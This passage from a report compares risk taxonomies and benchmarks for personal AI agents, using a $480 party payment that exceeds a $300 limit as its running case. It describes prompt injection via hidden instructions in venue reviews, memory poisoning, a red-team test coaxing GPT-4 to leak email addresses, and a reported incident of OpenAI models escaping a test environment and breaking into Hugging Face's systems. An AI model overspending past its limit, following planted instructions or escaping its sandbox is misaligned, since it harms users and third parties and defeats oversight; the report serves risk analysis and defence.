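Solove's categories protect the person the information is about, whoever holds it. Data minimisation, as the working group describes it, depends on what the user intended. The two standards give the same result in the original party example, because the parent only wanted to update the families, which did not require sharing the diagnosis.

Now suppose the parent writes, "Explain to everyone why there won't be any strobe lights." The explanation is the boy's diagnosis, so the agent has to share it to do what the parent intended. The message would pass a test of data minimisation, but the boy is no better off than before, and his mother still hasn't agreed to the disclosure.

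A human assistant who had read the mother's email would probably mention that she had written in confidence, and then let the parent decide. A benchmark could reward an agent for doing the same. The agent wouldn't be overruling the parent, who could send the same message by hand, or lecturing people about their friends' privacy, which would soon drive users away. To score this behavior, testers would need to record what the user wants and, following the theory of contextual integrity, the terms on which each person in the simulation shared information.

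Testers could also check how the agent responds if the mother later writes to ask what it has stored about her son, or asks it to delete the diagnosis. An agent that takes instructions only from its user would ignore her. A benchmark that measures only leaks would miss this problem, which falls under Solove's category of exclusion.

People like the mother gain less from a published score than users do. MLCommons wants its benchmarks to help consumers decide what to buy, and she isn't buying an agent. She benefits only if other parents choose agents that protect their friends, or if regulators and companies insist on that protection.

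### What industry authorship changes

Companies that build agents know a lot about how agents fail, and they are more likely to run tests that they helped design. MLCommons has brought rivals together before. In June 2025 it announced a joint project on the reliability of agents with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, universities and other organisations (MLCommons, 2025). A test that all these companies accept could affect more products than a stricter one that they ignore.

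The companies also have an interest in what counts as a failure. They will readily agree that an agent shouldn't leak a Social Security number, because the leak hurts them too. They have less reason to object when an agent works as designed and its provider collects a lot of information, as when Muse updates its files on users' friends and relatives every hour. If testers treat these files as a feature and check only whether they leak, Meta could get an excellent score while keeping them.

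Nothing suggests that the working group has weakened a category for this reason. But it presents privacy partly as a commercial problem, warning that without shared standards the risks "will slow AI adoption for consumers and enterprises alike". This gives the group more reason to fix the failures that put customers off, which are mostly the ones customers can see.

The draft is harder to judge without its authors' affiliations, because readers can't tell how many of the 19 work for companies that sell agents. MLCommons named the organisations behind its 2025 project, so it could easily do the same here. It could also publish the comments it receives and say which ones it rejected.

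Participants at the June workshop suggested dividing the work, with MLCommons measuring how agents handle data and other bodies defining good behavior. One candidate was the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the Model Context Protocol. It wouldn't add much independence, since AI companies helped found it. The taxonomy has also begun to define good behavior, because any list of failures implies how an agent should behave.

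Another idea from the workshop is that insurers could set premiums using benchmarks of how often an agent fails, so careless companies would pay more without any new law. But insurers would have little basis for pricing a harm that the benchmarks left out, and people who can't identify an agent's provider file few claims when the agent harms them.

MLCommons has a better model in its own medical work. The committee that oversees its tests of medical AI includes doctors, regulators and hospitals' legal staff, who help ensure that the tests measure what matters in practice. A similar committee for personal agents could include data protection authorities and consumer groups, as well as parents, teachers and shopkeepers who deal with other people's agents. They would be more likely than an engineer to ask why the agent had kept the boy's diagnosis at all.

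## Frameworks that sort risks by cause, failure or harm, and what they leave out

The MLCommons draft covers privacy, so it barely applies to a parent whose agent spends $480 on a party with a $300 limit. Broader frameworks do cover payments, and there are many of them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 74 frameworks that found 1,725 risks and sorted most of them into 24 kinds.

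Some of these frameworks sort risks by what failed, some by what the agent can do, and others by who was harmed. The choice affects which problems a company fixes and how many incidents it counts.

### What broke?

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its list of serious security flaws in web applications, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, a large community of practitioners developed the agentic list and experts reviewed it. The categories include goal hijacking, where an outsider changes what the agent is trying to do, and memory poisoning, where the agent stores false information and relies on it later. Others cover tool misuse and errors that cascade from one step to the next.

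Ten categories are few enough to remember, and most of them can be turned into tests. A security team worried about goal hijacking can plant instructions in a venue's reviews and see whether the agent follows them. But a security list works best against deliberate attacks. It is less useful when the agent loses the family's money simply by misreading a price.

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a list of agents' failure modes that covers safety as well as security. The list separates failures that are new with agents, such as an attack that spreads from one agent to another, from older ones that agents inherit, such as hallucination. A company that already tests chatbots can use this distinction to decide which tests to add.

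### What can the agent do?

A long list of failures doesn't tell a company which ones to worry about. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose starting from the agent's capabilities, or what it can do without help. Khoo and Foo work for GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The paper found that security methods such as threat modelling, which OWASP used in an earlier paper on agents, were too complex for developers without security training.

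The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, or ARC, sorts capabilities into three groups: thinking (such as planning), interacting (such as searching the web or making payments) and operating computer systems (such as running code). It lists more risks for an agent that can search and make payments than for one that can only search. It also assigns every agent a basic set of risks from its parts, such as its memory, and from its design, such as who has access to what.

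Capabilities are more stable than tools. Several search services do the same job, so a separate rule for each would soon go out of date. A tool can also do many things, so a single rule for it would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others.

Each risk in ARC's register must come from one of these elements, involve a failure, and lead to at least one listed hazard. A failure occurs when the agent makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. Khoo and colleagues advise organisations to keep only risks that research or real cases support. This excludes far-fetched risks, but it could also exclude a harm that nobody has reported yet.

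The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each. In one worked example, a company has an agent that searches the web and writes research reports. The company must act on any risk with

impact ≥ 3 and likelihood ≥ 4.

Prompt injection through a malicious website scores 4 for impact, because a manipulated agent could do harm outside the system and damage the company's reputation. It scores 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done it in real cases and don't need access to the system. It passes both tests, so the developers have to add controls, such as a filter that looks for hidden instructions. Poor alignment of the model with its instructions scores only 2 for impact and 1 for likelihood, because the agent has a narrow task and a person reads its reports.

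Of the 38 risks that apply to this agent, ten pass both tests, and these require 17 controls. In a second example, about an agent that writes and deploys web apps, the company lowers the minimum likelihood to 3 and keeps 25 of 48 risks. The published register lists only 46 risks, so the exact counts are less reliable than the method.

Setting separate minimums for impact and likelihood can produce odd priorities. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would fail the first company's test, while one with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 would pass. If the company multiplied the scores, as in NIST's privacy formula, the first risk would score higher, 15 to 12. An organisation that uses ARC should probably look at every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems.

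The scores also depend on who the impact is measured for. The $480 payment fits the register's risk of "unauthorised execution of business transactions", which covers payments beyond an agreed limit. An agent's provider might give it an impact of 1 or 2, because overspending by $180 on one party is trivial to a large company. The risk would then fall below the minimum however often it happened. If it happened on 1,000 out of a million errands, families would overpay by $180,000 in total.

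Khoo and colleagues wrote ARC for organisations that govern their own systems, so scoring from the organisation's point of view makes sense. A provider of personal agents would also have to score the impact on its users, but ARC includes no instruction to do so. ARC's suggested controls for transactions would suit personal agents, though. One is to ask the user before any payment. Another is to let the agent only propose payments and have separate software carry them out. If that software enforced the $300 limit, it would stop the $480 payment whatever had gone wrong in the agent.

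Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested ARC empirically. The two worked examples are hypothetical, so they can't show that developers who fill in such a register build safer agents, though this is plausible.

### Who gets hurt?

In November, F-Secure (2026), a Finnish company that sells security software to consumers, published a taxonomy of 26 ways AI can harm consumers. Telecompaper's *F-Secure publishes 'AI Harms Taxonomy' to highlight risks to consumers* reports that the taxonomy traces the path each harm takes to a person. It maps the harms across five types of relationship and 19 intermediary layers, and includes 24 defences that act at different points.

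People can use a list of harms without knowing how an agent works. The parent knows that $480 is gone, but may never learn whether the cause was a misread price or a hidden instruction. Tracing the path from cause to harm is also useful, because the agent is rarely the only place to stop a harm. A booking site, a wallet and a card network may sit between the agent and the parent's bank account, and any of them could flag the payment.

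F-Secure makes its money protecting consumers, so it has a reason to emphasise harms that a product can block, though those harms are still real. A taxonomy of harms to consumers also doesn't easily cover people who bought nothing, such as Scott Shambaugh or the guest with a nut allergy.

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, argued that existing taxonomies often overlook the wider public. Their taxonomy covers harms from algorithms and automation in general, so people can classify a harm without first deciding whether the system counts as an agent. This helps victims, who often can't tell whether it does.

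### One payment under four frameworks

Cause, event and impact are separate facts about an incident, but many risk lists mix them. *Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, objects to lists that treat prompt injection and unauthorised access as alternatives. Prompt injection is a cause and unauthorised access is a result, so a single incident can involve both.

*Agent DoG* labels every incident by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the real-world harm. It lists eight sources, from malicious users to the model's own mistakes, and ten kinds of harm, from financial loss to damaged relationships. Any source can lead to any harm, so these 18 labels can describe 80 combinations, each of which would need its own entry in a flat list.

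MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* sorts incidents into 13 types of harm, such as physical harm and financial loss, but does not record their causes or the failures involved.

The table applies four frameworks to the $480 payment, with a column for each possible cause: a misread price, a hidden instruction to pay a fake booking company, and a pre-ticked box that adds a $180 host.

| Framework | Misread price | Hidden instruction | Pre-ticked box |
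|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | Tool misuse, at a stretch | Goal hijacking | No clear category |
| ARC (Khoo and colleagues) | Unauthorised transaction; unreliable model | Unauthorised transaction; prompt injection | Unauthorised transaction; perhaps prompt injection |
| *Agent DoG*: source | The model's own failure | Indirect prompt injection | Misleading information |
| *Agent DoG*: failure | Flawed reasoning | Unconfirmed action | Unsafe interaction with a deceptive page |
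| *Agent DoG*: harm | Financial | Financial | Financial |
| MIT's harm types | Financial loss | Financial loss | Financial loss |

The frameworks are most consistent in how they classify the hidden instruction, which security researchers have studied for years, and least consistent on the pre-ticked box. ARC's description of prompt injection mentions form fields with "manipulative cues", which could include the box. But the box gives the agent no instructions. It works because the agent fails to object. The box fits better in *Agent DoG*, which lists interacting with deceptive elements of a page as a type of failure.

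ARC lists nine types of hazard, but none is a user losing money. One covers users' safety, but only physical and psychological harm. Another covers crimes such as fraud, which fits only the hidden instruction. The register mentions financial loss from unauthorised transactions, but this refers to the organisation's loss. ARC therefore includes a risk that fits the case of a family paying $180 too much because of a misread price, but no hazard that fits it.

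The word "unauthorised" is also ambiguous. In ARC, the payment is unauthorised because it exceeded the limit, but under Regulation E a bank may call it authorised because the parent gave the agent access to the account. A provider could therefore record an unauthorised transaction in its incident log while the bank refuses a refund, and both could be following their own definitions correctly.

### What the labels do to incident counts

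Suppose 1,000 families report that their agent overpaid. In 600 cases it misread a price, in 300 it left a box ticked, and in 100 it followed a hidden instruction (a prompt injection). A list sorted by harm would show 1,000 financial losses, while a security team that counts only attacks would record 100 incidents. If the provider blocked every prompt injection, the security team's count would fall to zero, but only 10% fewer families would overpay.

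The family can report the harm at once, but the source can usually be found only in the provider's logs, if at all. If a form asks families for the source, they will guess. It would be better to record the harm first and leave the source as "unknown" until someone has examined the logs. Separate labels for harm and source make this possible, whereas with a flat list, people have to pick a category before they know enough.

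The Shanghai laboratory also trained small AI models to assign its labels. The models read the whole record of what an agent did, because the agent's last message can look harmless even if an earlier step was harmful. Such a model could sort thousands of incidents quickly, but it needs these records, which journalists and victims seldom have.

MIT applies its 13 types of harm to incidents in the AI Incident Database. An AI model reads the reports and rates each type of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT says the model's ratings match the experts' consensus about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. An incident can cause several types of harm, so adding the totals for each type would count some incidents more than once.

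The scale doesn't suit the small losses that shopping agents are most likely to cause. Its lowest level, negligible, also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a minor overcharge may get the same rating as no loss. MIT also warns that the scale doesn't capture diffuse harms that build up over many events. If an agent with ten million users cost each $15 a month in worse purchases, the total would be $1.8 billion a year, but no single purchase would look like an incident.

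None of the four sets of categories separates harm to the user from harm to a third party. A wasted taxi fare would count as a financial loss whether Matt Robb or the buyer of his keyboard had paid it. Anyone counting incidents could fix this by adding a field for who was harmed, which would at least show whether safeguards for users also helped other people.

### Guidance that says who should act

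A list of risks doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's media and technology regulator launched in January 2026, tries to connect risks with responsibilities. It recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent, keep people meaningfully accountable, introduce technical controls and help end users act responsibly.

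A provider that followed this guidance would cap what the agent can spend on a party, decide which of its staff are responsible for failures, test the payment process and explain the agent's limits to the parent. That explanation has to be realistic about what parents can do. A parent can choose a spending limit of $300, but can't be expected to notice that the agent has misread the venue's price list.

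UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity followed in February 2026 with a risk management profile that adapts NIST's general framework to agents. The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the party, *map* would mean working out who could lose money or privacy, and *measure* testing how often the agent exceeds a limit.

Both documents are voluntary, so neither gives the parent a claim against a provider that ignores it. They could still help indirectly, for example if a court or regulator used them to judge whether a provider had taken reasonable care.

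Another problem, raised in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, is that NIST's four functions describe what an organisation does, not how its system behaves. A company could hold every meeting and write every document the functions call for and still have an agent that overpays, so someone also has to check the agent itself.

### What the frameworks cover least

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, compared its eight published risk categories with 18 outside frameworks, including laws, technical standards and academic lists. Privacy had a close match in 12 of them and security in 11, but agentic AI had one in only five. The EU's AI Act and NIST's general framework matched agentic AI weakly, and the other 11 frameworks didn't match it at all.

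Timing explains much of this gap. Laws and standards take years to negotiate, while *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* estimates that agents went from novelty to widespread deployment in about 18 months. Every binding framework in the comparison predates agents or appeared as they were emerging. The paper says all the frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later, but its chart includes a close match on agents with AIR 2024, a list of risks from government rules and company policies.

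The count is a weak measure of legal protection because a law can apply to agents without mentioning them, as the British regulators insist. Eticas also matched the frameworks against its own categories by hand, and it sells audits to companies that need help with the gaps. The comparison is more useful to auditors, who can see from it that a checklist based only on the AI Act would cover little of what an agent does with its tools.

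Eticas hasn't yet published its category for over-reliance, loss of skills and loss of human control, because it considers the category unfinished. These are among the harms the CMA worries about most. They are also among the hardest to test for, since they develop in people over months.

MIT also had an AI model rate how well roughly 1,000 government documents covered each of the 24 kinds of risk, then ranked the risks by how many documents covered them. The documents came from AGORA, a collection from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

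| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Multi-agent risks matter most for personal agents. They include risks from a buyer's agent bargaining with a seller's, or from several sellers' agents keeping prices high without agreeing to. Economic devaluation may matter too, for example if a human travel agent's customers all switch to software. Governments have written much more about security and privacy, which they already knew how to regulate, than about either of these.

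The ranking is weak evidence about the world as a whole, because most of the documents are US government proposals in English, many of which never became law. MIT found that the model tended to rate documents as covering a risk when they only used governance language, so the ratings may overstate coverage. A risk that appears in few documents could still be covered by one good law.

### What 272 experts fear most

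In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from around the world to rate the same 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and reading the reasons helps separate real disagreements from misunderstandings.

The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that things carry on as usual and once assuming that people take practical steps to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or lasting damage to democracy around the world.

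The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the world carries on as usual. The highest figure published for the top risks was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or the ability to design weapons. The experts expected practical safeguards to help, but still gave five risks more than a 10% chance and all 24 more than 5%. The five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

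Power centralisation and environmental harm are also among the five risks that the fewest documents cover in MIT's ranking. Both studies use the same 24 kinds of risk, so they can be compared fairly directly. Together they give a better reason to look for gaps than either study alone, but they don't prove that governments have the wrong priorities, because the experts could be wrong and most of the documents come from one country.

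The probabilities are hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks overlap, so the figure implied by the experts' answers is lower, though still high. A $100 billion loss may also be much easier to reach than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. They describe the results as a summary of beliefs, so the ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

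Risks with the same average severity can also differ in their chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for the first and 16.6% for the second. A government that wants to prevent disasters might therefore prioritize different risks from one that wants to reduce total harm.

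The study is least helpful about everyday harm from agents. On its scale, a financial loss had to reach at least $1 million to count as "substantial", the middle of the five levels. The $480 payment is far below that, as is almost any other loss from planning a birthday party. Everyday losses count as substantial only if someone adds them up. The results also don't show how much of the danger comes from agents that act for individuals, because the experts rated AI risks in general.

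The experts' answers about responsibility apply more directly. They judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because those best placed to reduce the risks don't bear most of the harm. The experts rated finance, information and national security as the three most vulnerable sectors. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers say it didn't influence the data or the results.

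### Do technical categories push people aside?

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) think the choice of categories helps explain why victims get so little attention. Institutions build taxonomies for their own purposes, and companies need ones that help them set priorities and satisfy regulators. When a company describes risk as a property of its model, the natural fix is a better model or filter. In their view, this "privileges technical interventions over questions of rights, accountability, and remedy".

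In one of their examples, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News reports described a "rogue" agent. An independent investigation treated governance as outside its scope, although it described several human decisions that contributed to the break-in. Readers who heard only about the rogue agent would ask how to control it, and might not ask who had chosen the settings or what OpenAI owed Hugging Face for the harm.

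The same thing could happen with the $480 payment. If the provider labels it "goal hijacking", its engineers will probably build a filter against hidden instructions. The filter may protect other families, but the label doesn't make anyone responsible for repaying this one.

ARC and Eticas partly support this criticism. ARC counts damage to a company's reputation as an impact but has no hazard for a user's lost money. Eticas lists redress under a company's accountability, alongside responsibilities and decision rights, so a company with a complaints procedure could do well on that item without refunding anyone.

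*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* also contains the best reply from the engineers' side, although it wasn't responding to Domino and Weedon. It argues that naming a risk is the easy part, and that a taxonomy "functions as a glossary" unless somebody also designs a test for each risk, scores the result and turns the score into a judgement that a company can't dismiss.

It demonstrates this with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Testers put email addresses into the text the model was working on and tried to get it to reveal them. It revealed none when they asked without giving examples. It revealed addresses in 51% of trials after they showed it one example of a model giving one away, and in 84% after three examples. The average is 45%, but Eticas grades by the worst result, so the model got an E, the lowest grade. The model is old, so the figures don't describe today's agents, but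 they do show that a right to privacy means more in practice when someone can demonstrate a breach.

Eticas's grading also takes account of people's situations. Leaks of personal data from a model's training get the worst severity rating once they happen in 30% of trials, while leaks of data that a user entered get it only at 60%. The threshold is lower for training data because the people whose details were in it have no idea that they are exposed, while users who enter data have some idea.

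That reasoning fails for personal agents. When a parent enters a guest's allergy, the parent knows the agent has that information, but the guest's family doesn't. The family is in much the same position as someone whose details were in the training data, so a leak of the allergy should arguably face the stricter standard. The engineers' method could easily handle this case once someone notices that the user and the person at risk are different people. Critics like Domino and Weedon can help engineers notice this, even engineers who dislike their vocabulary.

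*Agent DoG* suggests that the two approaches can be used together. An incident can be labeled with its technical source for engineers and its real-world harm for everyone else. But the parent still can't tell from a third label whom to ask for the money, so this addresses only half of the criticism.

Redress also needs less evidence than repair. A refund could depend only on showing that the limit was $300 and the agent paid $480. Similarly, UK banks normally have to refund an unauthorised payment even if nobody has caught the thief.

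A register like ARC's already pairs each risk with controls that make a failure less likely or less damaging. It could keep its technical categories and also list a remedy for each risk and who must provide it. For the $480 payment, a provider would then have to decide in advance whether to refund the extra $180, the full amount or nothing, and parents could compare these policies before choosing an agent.
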